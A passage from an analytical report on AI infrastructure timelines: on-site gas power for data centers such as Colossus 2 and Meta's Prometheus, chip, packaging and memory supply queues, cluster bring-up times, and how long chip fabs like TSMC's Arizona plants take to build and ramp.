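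| Abilene gas plant, 360 MW | Order and land clearing, December 2024 | Completion, January 2026 | 13 months | Satellite images and company announcements |

On-site generation is still small compared with what AI data centers need. In *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Cleanview counted about 2 gigawatts running at US data centers in 2026 and expected 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. Cleanview said the total could reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about half of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need by then. On-site generation would have to more than quadruple in one year, during a turbine shortage, to reach 13 gigawatts, so that figure looks more like an upper limit than a likely outcome.

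### How Colossus 2 got its power

xAI put the gas turbines for its second Memphis data center just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, as Epoch AI suggests. It also built a battery facility at the data center.

A satellite image from 8 September 2025 shows the batteries connected to the building but the turbines not yet fully connected. By 19 October, when Epoch dates the first cluster's opening, the turbines appeared to be ready too. Electricity was therefore probably one of the last things needed, and it delayed the opening by at most six weeks after the September image. The delay may have been shorter, since satellites can't show whether the racks inside were ready.

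The company kept adding turbines and batteries over the winter. In about nine months it went from a few unconnected turbines to enough generation for about 900 megawatts of IT load, slightly more than the cooling could handle. Epoch expects the company to have enough power for 1.5 gigawatts of IT load in February 2027 but permanent cooling for only about 1.4 gigawatts, so it would have to bring in mobile coolers to use all the power.

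Few other builders can fully copy xAI's approach. They would need a gas supply, a site for the turbines close enough to connect, and a regulator who will approve them quickly. xAI could choose between two states because it was building next to a state border.

### Meta's tents at Prometheus

Meta started Prometheus with conventional buildings, which Cleanview says took two to three years each. It then switched part of the project to tents of about 125,000 square feet. To power them, it signed a ten-year deal with the pipeline company Williams for two 200-megawatt off-grid gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North.

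Cleanview, citing city permits, says that Meta started five of the tents between April and June 2026. The year should probably be 2025, because Epoch AI found that land was being cleared for five tents in June 2025, and all five had roofs by January 2026.

There are 18 tents in Epoch's timeline, in three sets of six, and each set depends on its own plant:

| Tents | State of construction | Power plant | Start of operation |
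|---|---|---|---|
| Southern set | Five of six structurally complete by May 2026 | Socrates South, 200 MW | Four tents by 31 August 2026, the rest in November (est.) |
| First northern set | Five roofs on by January 2026, all six complete by August | Socrates North, 200 MW | November 2026 (est.) |
| Second northern set | Begun by March 2026, complete by August | Socrates the Younger, up to 250 MW | July 2028 (est.) |

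At the southern set, all ten turbines that Epoch could count were in place by 12 March 2026, but crews were still working on the plant and the tents in mid-May. The drone video of 31 August showed four of the six tents (67%) running and about 139 megawatts of turbines in operation, 69% of the plant's capacity. The two observations support each other because the percentages are similar.

The first northern set of tents waited longer. A drone video of 19 August showed three small diesel generators running at Socrates North, but no turbines. A full set of turbines was in place by 8 September but wasn't yet operating. Epoch estimated that the plant would start on 30 November, based on documents with dates ranging from the third quarter to late 2026. By that estimate, the first five tents had finished roofs for more than ten months before they ran, about twice as long as Epoch usually allows.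 Part of that time went into fitting them out, but they looked complete by the end of August, so the last three months were a wait for the power plant.

The second northern set of six tents, which would hold about 175,000 H100-equivalents, will probably wait far longer for electricity. Meta put the tents up in under eight months, but their power plant is due in the third quarter of 2028, which would leave them idle for about 22 months. Epoch calls its July 2028 date conservative, and the tents could start sooner if Meta found another supply. Leaving them empty may be fairly cheap if Meta buys the chips only when the electricity is nearly available.

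Building data centers in tents shortens a project only if the power plant is ready in time. In October 2025, the ground at the Socrates South gas plant showed outlines where turbines would go, and Epoch expected full operation 13 and a half months later. Crusoe's plant at Abilene took about as long. A conventional data center on bare land takes about 16 months, so a gas plant started on the same day should be ready first. A tent takes about eight months and would have to wait another five for power. Because Meta builds faster, its schedule now depends on electricity instead of construction.

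### What fast power costs

Turbine prices have risen with demand. GE Vernova's gas equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% higher than those in the last quarter of 2025. The company said its price per kilowatt rose in the second quarter partly because customers bought more aeroderivatives, so buyers seem to be paying extra for speed. Its CEO, Scott Strazik, stressed that large turbines are more efficient than small ones, so small turbines also burn more gas for the same electricity.

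Builders accept these costs because idle chips cost more. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power costs $3.8 billion. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, each month of delay after the chips arrive wastes about $63 million. If on-site power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power and the site draws 130 megawatts in all, the extra cost is just under $5 million a month.

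Dedicated gas plants also harm the climate. Microsoft has pledged to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and a dedicated 2.67-gigawatt gas plant makes that harder. Chevron argues that keeping the plant off the regional grid means local households won't have to compete with the data center for power. Crusoe says its grid connection at Abilene lets it draw mainly on the region's growing supply of renewable energy, which a site running only on gas turbines can't do.

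Gas turbines also need air permits. Crusoe applied to Texas's environmental regulator in January 2025, a month after it had begun clearing land for the turbines. Starting construction before the permit is granted saves time, but a refusal or a long dispute would leave the developer with a half-built power plant. This would do the most harm at a site with no grid connection, since its chips can't run without the turbines.

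### Whether electricity is the binding limit

Global Data Center Hub argues that transformer supply now limits the AI boom, since chips are shipping in volume and money is plentiful. Manufacturers' long order backlogs support part of this argument. But if electricity were the main limit everywhere, most of the largest sites should have had to wait for power, and the evidence that they did is mixed.

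Prometheus, which has finished tents but no electricity, is the clearest example of a lack of power delaying a data center. At Colossus 2, power may have delayed the first cluster by a few weeks, but cooling has been at least as scarce since then. Amazon's latest buildings at New Carlisle were late because their cooling units were incomplete. Chips are also scarce because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and more power plants wouldn't increase the world's supply of chips.

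Electricity matters more to developers who start late. Crusoe ordered its turbines in 2024 and 2025, and Chevron in about 2024. A developer who begins in December 2026 with no turbines, transformers or substation will find large turbines sold out until about 2031 and will depend on small turbines and engines. The most important unknown is therefore how many of these manufacturers can produce. Strazik expected supply and demand for large turbines to roughly balance over the next five or six years, but he found it much harder to say how much the makers of smaller equipment could add.

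## How long does it take to get AI chips and turn them into a working cluster?

An AI chip takes roughly six to nine months to get from a blank silicon wafer to a rack at the data center, and a large building full of racks takes another three or four months to start up. A customer without a place in the production schedule has to wait for one before this work can finish. In late 2026, the wait for high-bandwidth memory was at least a year because Samsung and SK Hynix had already committed their 2027 output to other buyers.

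### From blank wafer to finished chip

A fab builds a chip layer by layer, and each layer needs several machines to deposit material, print a pattern and etch it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, said in 2021 that a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to get through a fab, and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. The longer range applies to AI processors, which use advanced processes.

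Technicians then test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks according to Epoch AI. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks, with a range of six to ten. Epoch chose these figures for a model of how many wafers and memory stacks AI chips use. They are typical durations from trade sources, not factory records.

High-bandwidth memory comes from other factories, has to arrive before packaging starts, and takes longer to make than the processors. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that it takes more than two quarters from wafer start to delivery. If a company started both on the same day, the processors would be ready for packaging after 15 to 24 weeks and would then wait at least 2 to 11 weeks for the memory. Chip designers avoid this wait by buying memory early. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and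 Epoch assumes that most of the portion for AI chips was high-bandwidth memory.

Customers can shorten the fab stage in a similar way. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes a "wafer bank" of part-finished wafers that TSMC holds for its customers. When a customer needs more chips, TSMC has only the last few steps left to do. This works only for companies that paid for the early steps months before.

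### From finished chip to running building

Contract manufacturers rarely publish how long they take to assemble, test and ship the servers and racks. A reasonable guess is four to six weeks in total.

The installation time is easier to measure, at least at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that the first building there received its first racks in June 2025 and was fully operational around 26 September. That is 13 to 17 weeks, depending on the exact day of the first delivery, which isn't public. The building's 50,000 chips fill roughly 700 racks, so crews got an average of 40 to 55 racks running each week.

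During those weeks, crews connect each rack to power and to the pipes that carry cooling liquid, run network cables between racks, load software and test everything, then replace whatever fails. Outsiders can't tell how long each job took, and crews may have spent some of the time waiting for deliveries or for rooms in the unfinished interior.

SpaceX took 91 days to install the first cluster at Colossus 2, which had about twice as many chips. This suggests that a larger order doesn't have to take longer to install if there are enough crews to work on several halls at once.

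A cluster can begin useful work well before its last rack is ready. OpenAI said on 22 July 2025 that it had begun running early training and inference jobs at Abilene, three to seven weeks after the first racks arrived.

The table adds up the steps for one building of that size. It assumes that the memory is already in stock.

| Step | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer goes through the fab | 14–20 | Semiconductor Industry Association, advanced processes |
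| Wafer testing and cutting | 1–4 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 6–10 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Server and rack assembly, shipping | 4–6 | Guess |
| Installation, networking and fault-finding | 13–17 | First building at Abilene |
| Total | 38–57 | |

Getting AI chips and turning them into a working cluster takes about 9 to 13 months in total, though the first jobs could run two or three months before the cluster is finished. Buyers have often received chips faster than this, probably because they ordered chips that were already in production. Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year, and Meta took six months to add 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips to its research cluster.

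### How early customers hold their places

The 9 to 13 months don't include waiting for a production slot. A company like Nvidia has wafers entering TSMC's fabs all the time because it booked the capacity years earlier, but a newcomer has to wait for a slot first.

A chip designer commits to a manufacturer at the design stage, because a design fits one manufacturer's process and moving it to another means redoing much of the work. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product for it, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC learns its customers' product plans several years ahead and builds capacity to match.

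Large customers also commit a great deal of money. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion in November (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Its memory commitments were $160 billion in August (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). That is more than four times world spending on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, though the commitments may include ordinary memory, whose price has also risen. Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards on which the finished packages sit.

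Outbidding other buyers for wafers is hard, even for a rich newcomer. Wei said that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it. A seller that keeps its price below what desperate buyers would pay has to choose among them some other way, and TSMC says that it works out the allocation with its existing customers.

TSMC also wants to know that its chips won't end up in storage. Wei said in July that the company was checking the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call, reports that by then TSMC was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. TSMC would probably see a state with money but no building as a bad risk. The state can't easily solve this by building first, because the building might then stand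 empty for a year or more.

Customers' places in the queue can change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still held most of TSMC's advanced capacity in September, but that Amazon had won a larger share of 3-nanometer production after sending TSMC more chip designs. Amazon was already a customer with finished designs.

Most states would buy from Nvidia or another designer that already has wafers, packaging and memory, rather than order from TSMC, so their wait would depend mainly on the designer's queue. Nvidia's finance chief expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). During that period, Nvidia's sales to a new buyer would mostly reduce the supply left for other buyers.

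The main exception is chips that are already in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and probably meant to sell them to China once the US government approved the exports. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so this was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than two thirds of the computing power of the whole Abilene campus. A buyer who obtained these chips would have skipped every step in the table up to rack assembly. Such stockpiles are unusual in a shortage, and this one existed only because of export controls.

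Renting chips is faster still but works only on a small scale. Epoch AI says that cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of chips, in some cases a few days ahead. That is enough for experiments but far too little for a frontier training run in late 2026.

### Where the queue stood in late 2026

Wafers, packaging and memory were all short at the same time. Wei said in January that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July he said the gap between supply and demand was "so big". Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from above 30% in April to slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October, when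 it left its capital spending budget unchanged. TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest type, in 2027. It is also converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips, which is quicker than waiting for new fabs, according to 张's account.

Packaging was at least as tight. Wei said in July that a shortage of TSMC's packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, that could meet some of the demand. Epoch AI had found that memory replaced packaging as the scarcest part during 2025, but demand for packaging seems to have caught up again. Epoch AI's figures, drawn from industry reports, put CoWoS packaging capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. By these figures, capacity grew about 43% in 2026, while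 Wei said in April that demand was growing at roughly 80% a year (Brown, 2026, *TSMC's Q1 Call*).

The industry expects a bigger jump in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk that TSMC's monthly output would at least double that year. New packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and in July TSMC had not yet decided which equipment makers would get the orders. Machines ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would still have to install them. A newcomer that wanted TSMC to add packaging capacity just for its order would face the same delay.

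The memory makers gave the firmest statements about supply. Samsung told investors on 29 October that it had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and that customers were still asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). It had long-term contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others. SK Hynix had also settled its 2027 volumes and prices (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

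SK Hynix went further and called its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029. But its signed long-term agreements, with 14 major customers, take up only part of its production capacity, though more than half for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company was still negotiating the rest. The agreements usually last five years and require deposits, as 董 reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). A newcomer could in principle still win some of the unsigned supply for 2028 or 2029, but it would compete with established customers who, SK Hynix says, want more than twice what it can supply.

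Some of that demand may not be real, because customers who expect to get less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Wei made this point about his own customers in July, saying that each tells him the truth but that all their truths added together are not the truth. Deposits make exaggeration expensive, so the signed contracts are better evidence of demand than the requests.

Some customers have asked SK Hynix for stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12, another sign that the shortage is serious. Twenty-four chips make two 12-chip stacks or three 8-chip stacks, so customers can build more processors from the same supply, each with less memory. SK Hynix expects supply to allow the combined sales volume of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory to grow by about 25% in 2027, while it expects cloud companies' capital spending to rise by more than 60%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable,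 because part of the extra spending will go on higher prices.

Estimates of when the shortage will end differ by years. Epoch expects it to last through 2027, Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to persist until 2030. SK Hynix had an 80% operating margin in the third quarter and is asking customers to sign five-year contracts, so it benefits if they expect a long shortage.

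For a newcomer, the settled 2027 contracts matter more than the end date. Suppose a government with a finished chip design placed an order in December 2026, and TSMC found wafers and packaging slots for it immediately. If the first high-bandwidth memory arrived in January 2028, the remaining steps would take 23 to 33 weeks, and the first building would be fully running between June and August 2028. That is 18 to 20 months after the order, of which the work takes 9 to 13 months. Even this is optimistic because it assumes that a memory maker gives a new customer some of its first 2028 output. Micron, the third maker, could shorten the wait if it had memory to spare.

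### Why a frontier training run can't start at once

A training run is a single job spread across many chips, so one broken chip or loose cable can stop the whole run. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a job that filled the first building at Abilene would stop about once an hour. Engineers save the model's state often and restart from the last save, but each stop still wastes some time on every chip.

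A new cluster is less reliable than a settled one because faulty parts and badly seated cables tend to show up in the first weeks of heavy use. Operators therefore usually run test jobs, first on a few racks and then on larger groups, and replace what breaks. The software also needs adjusting when the chips or network are of a new type, since a program that ran well on the previous generation may leave many of the new chips waiting for data.

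These problems affect inference much less, because a failed server interrupts only its own jobs and an owner can use each rack once it passes its tests. A state that wanted to serve many users could therefore start earning some revenue from a new building within weeks of the first delivery. To train a frontier model, it would have to wait until most of the chips worked together reliably and, if the run needed more than one building, until the network between the buildings worked too.

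## How long does it take to build a chip fab and bring it to full output?

A new fab has taken about two years on average to go from groundbreaking to first production, and advanced fabs often take longer. TSMC allows two to three years for construction and another one to two for output to reach its target. Its first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years to reach volume production and was still increasing output in July 2026, more than five years after groundbreaking. A chipmaker that already runs fabs can get some extra output sooner by converting older production lines or moving machines into an existing building.

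### From an empty site to full output

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a fab needs land free of earthquakes and away from highways and railways, because small vibrations disturb the machines. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The company needs permits for the building and separate permits for the specialized gases and chemicals. The gas and chemical permits can delay a fab even after the building is finished.

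Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, a hall where filters keep dust off the wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives figures from Exyte, which designs and builds fabs. A typical fab has 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Over two years, that is full-time work for 7,500 to 10,000 people. TSMC (2022) counted over 10,000 construction workers in Arizona, where it was building two fabs at once. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, of which only $4–6 billion pays for the structure and most of the rest pays for machines.

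There are about 2,000 of these machines, which the industry calls tools, and each needs around 50 connections to power, water, gases and exhaust. Crews therefore have to make roughly 100,000 connections in a room that must stay clean. One EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, and the number of EUV machines ASML can build is a separate limit.

Once the tools work, engineers qualify the line, which means showing that it reliably makes good chips. They run test wafers, measure the results, adjust the tools and try again. A wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to get through an advanced fab, so engineers can complete only about three full rounds in a year. They save some time by testing short sequences of steps separately. Customers then have to check their own designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

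After a fab makes its first chips, its output grows as it processes more wafers and a larger share of the chips work. For example, about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100 fit on a wafer. If a fab starts with 10,000 wafers a month and half the chips work, it makes 300,000 good ones a month. At 30,000 wafers a month, with 80% of the chips working, it makes 1.44 million, almost five times as many. The date of first production is therefore a poor guide to when a state would have chips in quantity. Companies also separate risk production, when customers buy early wafers before the process is fully proven, from volume production. For A14, the process that will follow its 2-nanometer one, TSMC plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

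Some of this work can overlap. By Exyte's figures, US builders start construction in month 14, although design and permits can run until month 20. A company can order tools and train engineers while the building goes up, and it can install tools in the first finished part of the cleanroom while crews complete the rest. But a fab can't process a wafer from start to finish until at least one tool of every kind is working, and engineers can't raise the yield until the line is making wafers. The shell, the tools, qualification and the ramp therefore usually determine how long a fab takes to reach full output.

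### Why the averages for different countries disagree

VerWey used the World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to study 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Exyte's best-known figures are 19 months for a fab in Taiwan and 38 months for one in the United States. The table compares the two sources.

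| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Design and permits before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe | 690 days (23 months), with the Middle East | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
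| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – | – |
| United States | 736 days (24 months), all the Americas | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months, Singapore and Malaysia only |

VerWey's figures start at construction, while Exyte's also include the months of design and permitting before it. Without those months, Exyte's figure for Taiwan is 13 months, 8 fewer than VerWey's. Exyte probably stops counting when the building is ready for tools, since 13 months is hardly enough to build a cleanroom and also install and qualify 2,000 tools. If so, the time until a fab produces chips is Exyte's total plus most of a year, or more with an inexperienced workforce.

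They also cover different kinds of fab. Exyte describes modern ones that cost over $20 billion, while VerWey's averages include many small fabs and fabs that make older types of chip. Large fabs took longer in Taiwan, where those with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month averaged 731 days. In China, large fabs took slightly less time than the rest, so size isn't the whole explanation. The United States built no fab that large on a new site in those 30 years.

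The 736 days in the table is an average for all the Americas over three decades. VerWey's figures for the United States alone rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days, about 30 months, in the 2010s. The number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22 over the same period, so crews had fewer chances to practice. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642.

VerWey's numbers are probably a little too low for the most recent fabs, because the sample includes only projects that had reached production by December 2020. It therefore includes a fab begun in 2018 only if it took less than three years, and leaves out slower ones.

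The title of VerWey's brief attributes slow American construction to permits. Permits obtained before groundbreaking can't explain why US fabs slowed from 665 to 918 days, because those days come after groundbreaking, but permits needed during construction might explain some of it. Exyte's figures are better evidence. An American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, with 8 of those months before construction and 11 during it. Exyte attributes the construction gap to round-the-clock work in Taiwan and to experienced Taiwanese builders, who need fewer detailed drawings. Even if the United States waived every permit, it would still be almost a year behind by these figures. Congress has already exempted certain fabs from federal environmental reviews.

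TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that, as a rule of thumb, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That makes three to five years from groundbreaking to full output. Wei was answering a question about a new competitor and had reason to make the business sound difficult. Still, VerWey's average times to first production, which include many simpler fabs, are close to the lower end of Wei's range for construction.

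The rule applies to companies that already have a working manufacturing process. Wei estimated in July that developing a new process first brings the total to five to seven years.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and now plans to spend $265 billion there on 12 facilities. The site is a good test of how long fabs take to build and bring to full output, because one experienced company is building several leading-edge fabs there, one after another.

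| Arizona fab | Construction starts | Building finished | Tools arrive | Volume production | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | April 2021 | July 2022 (structure) | December 2022 | October–December 2024 | 42–44 |
| Second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | By July 2025 | October–December 2026 | July–September 2027 (forecast) | At least 55 |
| Third (2 nm and below) | April 2025 | Unknown | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (forecast) | Unknown |
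| Fourth | Site preparation by July 2026 | – | – | None announced | – |
| Fifth | 4 December 2026 | – | – | None announced | – |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, whether production started in the fourth quarter of 2024 or in January 2025. TSMC has always given the fourth quarter of 2024, as in In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*. The January date comes from Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, a market research page that is also the source for the fab's early dates.

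The building went up fairly fast. Tools began to arrive 20 months after groundbreaking, compared with the 24 months that Exyte allows for construction in the United States. Getting from the first tools to volume production was slower and took another 22 to 24 months. In July 2023, TSMC said it didn't have enough skilled workers to install the equipment and postponed production from 2024 to 2025. Production still began in 2024, narrowly meeting the original date.

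Yields at TSMC's Arizona fab are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, so the ramp has mostly been a matter of increasing volume. The only public volume figures come from a weak source, Wikiwand's *TSMC Arizona*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, which gives a starting output of 10,000 wafers a month and a planned output of 30,000. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the fab as still ramping production in late July 2026. If that is right, the fab has already taken longer than five years, the upper end of Wei's rule.

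Even a fab making 10,000 wafers a month could, at a yield of 80%, produce 480,000 H100-sized chips a month. That would be enough in about three months to match all the compute at Colossus 2, if there were memory and packaging to go with them. A state that wanted only a few frontier clusters wouldn't need a very large fab, but the fab would have to be working already. Not all of the Arizona fab's wafers go to AI chips, since Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for iPhones, iPads and watches.

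The second fab has taken longer from groundbreaking, but TSMC seems to have chosen the slower pace. In December 2022 the company said that construction had begun and that production would start in 2026. By November 2024, the page on TSMC's grant from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the chip subsidy program, gave 2028 as the production date. Workers had raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). In July 2025, Wei told investors that construction was complete, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). But the tools were not due until the last quarter of 2026, more than a year later. Crews may have spent part of that time finishing the cleanroom.

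Then, in January 2026, TSMC moved production forward to the second half of 2027 because of demand for AI chips, after American customers asked it to hurry (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). In October it narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to 张. If TSMC meets that date, the second fab will need only 7 to 11 months from the first tools to volume production, compared with 22 to 24 at the first. This is the best evidence that TSMC is getting faster in Arizona, but it is a forecast that can't be confirmed until late 2027. Wei said in April that the company had gained a lot of experience there and was much more confident than a year earlier.

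The third fab shows no such improvement so far. TSMC broke ground in April 2025 and plans to move in tools in September 2027, 29 months later, compared with 20 months for the first fab. The third fab uses a newer process, and TSMC may also have less reason to rush it than the 3-nanometer fab that customers are asking for.

Permits don't seem to have delayed the later fabs much. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC was applying for a permit for the fourth fab, and by July crews were preparing the site. This is only a rough sign, because some site work can begin before all the permits are granted. But a company that expands on land it already owns, next to a fab the city already welcomes, can probably skip much of the 14 months that Exyte allows.

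TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date. At the pace of the first fab, it would reach volume production in mid-2030. It could do so between March and July 2029 if TSMC builds the shell as fast as it did at the first fab and installs and qualifies the tools as fast as it hopes to at the second. TSMC may also choose to build more slowly. When analysts asked in July for a timetable for the latest $100 billion of Arizona investment, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and its customers.

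So no later Arizona fab has yet gone from groundbreaking to output faster than the first.

### Kumamoto and Terafab

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is known for being built quickly. Construction began in April 2022, TSMC opened the building in February 2024, and mass production started at the end of that year, 32 months after construction began. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production at the same time, but its construction had started about a year earlier.

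But Kumamoto makes older types of chip, including image sensors for cameras, and an older process has fewer steps to install and qualify. Even so, its 32 months is well above VerWey's Japanese average of 19, so Kumamoto is fast only compared with Arizona. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, where construction had begun by January 2026, will be a more useful comparison. By April, TSMC had decided to make 3-nanometer chips there, with volume production planned for 2028. If it meets that date, the fab will have taken at least two years and perhaps three, against at least 55 months for the 3-nanometer fab in Arizona.

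Terafab, a joint venture between SpaceX and Tesla in Texas, is trying to go faster than any of these. It plans to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, at least 33 times what Epoch AI expected all US AI data centers to need by late 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives the planned size as 100 million square feet and the initial investment as $16.8 billion. Spending could eventually reach $119 billion, according to *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news article that reported the start of construction on 14 August.

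On a SpaceX conference call on 20 October, Musk said that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it. Terafab would have to go from groundbreaking to volume production in about two years. The average US fab of the 2010s took 30 months to reach any production, and TSMC, with decades of experience, took at least 42 in Arizona.

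Terafab has made modest progress so far. By late September, crews had poured concrete foundations and prepared the steel for the next sections but were still clearing land, according to Jin (2026), who described photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. The initial $16.8 billion is less than Exyte's estimate for a single leading-edge fab, so the first phase will probably be a small part of the plan.

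At Colossus 2, Musk's companies saved time by starting with a warehouse and buying chips that already worked. At Terafab they have no existing cleanroom, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a leading-edge fab. They would have to develop a manufacturing process or get one from another company.

张 reports that one such company, TSMC, was discussing in October whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. Wei was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant. Such a deal would give Terafab a proven process and experienced engineers, making the 2028 date more believable, but crews would still have to finish the building.

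### Getting more chips without waiting for a new fab

TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once it reached its target. Demand for AI chips has changed that, and in April 2026 TSMC announced three new 3-nanometer fabs, with production dates from early 2027 to 2028. It is also using several quicker methods to make more 3-nanometer chips in its existing fabs.

One way to add 3-nanometer capacity is to convert lines that make 5-nanometer chips. The two processes have much in common, so a chipmaker can keep many of the tools and add or upgrade the rest. Experienced staff are already there. Conversion reduces the output of 5-nanometer chips, which matters for AI because Nvidia's Blackwell processors come from the same family of processes. A converted line also tends to make fewer wafers than before, because 3-nanometer chips need more steps.

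TSMC hasn't published how much capacity the conversions add, but its sales give a rough upper limit. The share of wafer revenue from 3-nanometer chips rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 30% in the second, while total revenue grew by 12%. Sales of 3-nanometer chips therefore rose by about a third in three months, before any of the three new fabs had opened, while sales of 5-nanometer chips rose by only about 3%. Conversions probably account for only part of the 3-nanometer increase, because some of it may come from higher prices or from 3-nanometer lines that TSMC had already installed and was still ramping up. Conversions also can't continue at that rate for long, because TSMC has a limited number of 5-nanometer lines and customers who still want their output.

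TSMC is also trying to get more wafers out of its existing tools and sharing work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. A line with spare capacity can, for example, take over the less demanding steps in making a newer chip. TSMC gives no figure for these gains, but they are probably smaller, since a chipmaker already running its fabs nearly full has little spare capacity. Between April and October, TSMC raised its 2026 sales forecast by at most about 11%. Fabs opening in 2027 can't have contributed to that increase, and higher prices and the fast ramp of 2-nanometer chips presumably explain some of it.

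Putting tools into a building that is already up saves the most time. In April 2026, TSMC said it was adding a 3-nanometer fab at its site in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production in the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. In October it announced another one in Tainan for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* also lists that date. By Wei's rule, TSMC can't build a fab from nothing in that time, so it must have started the buildings before it announced what they would make.

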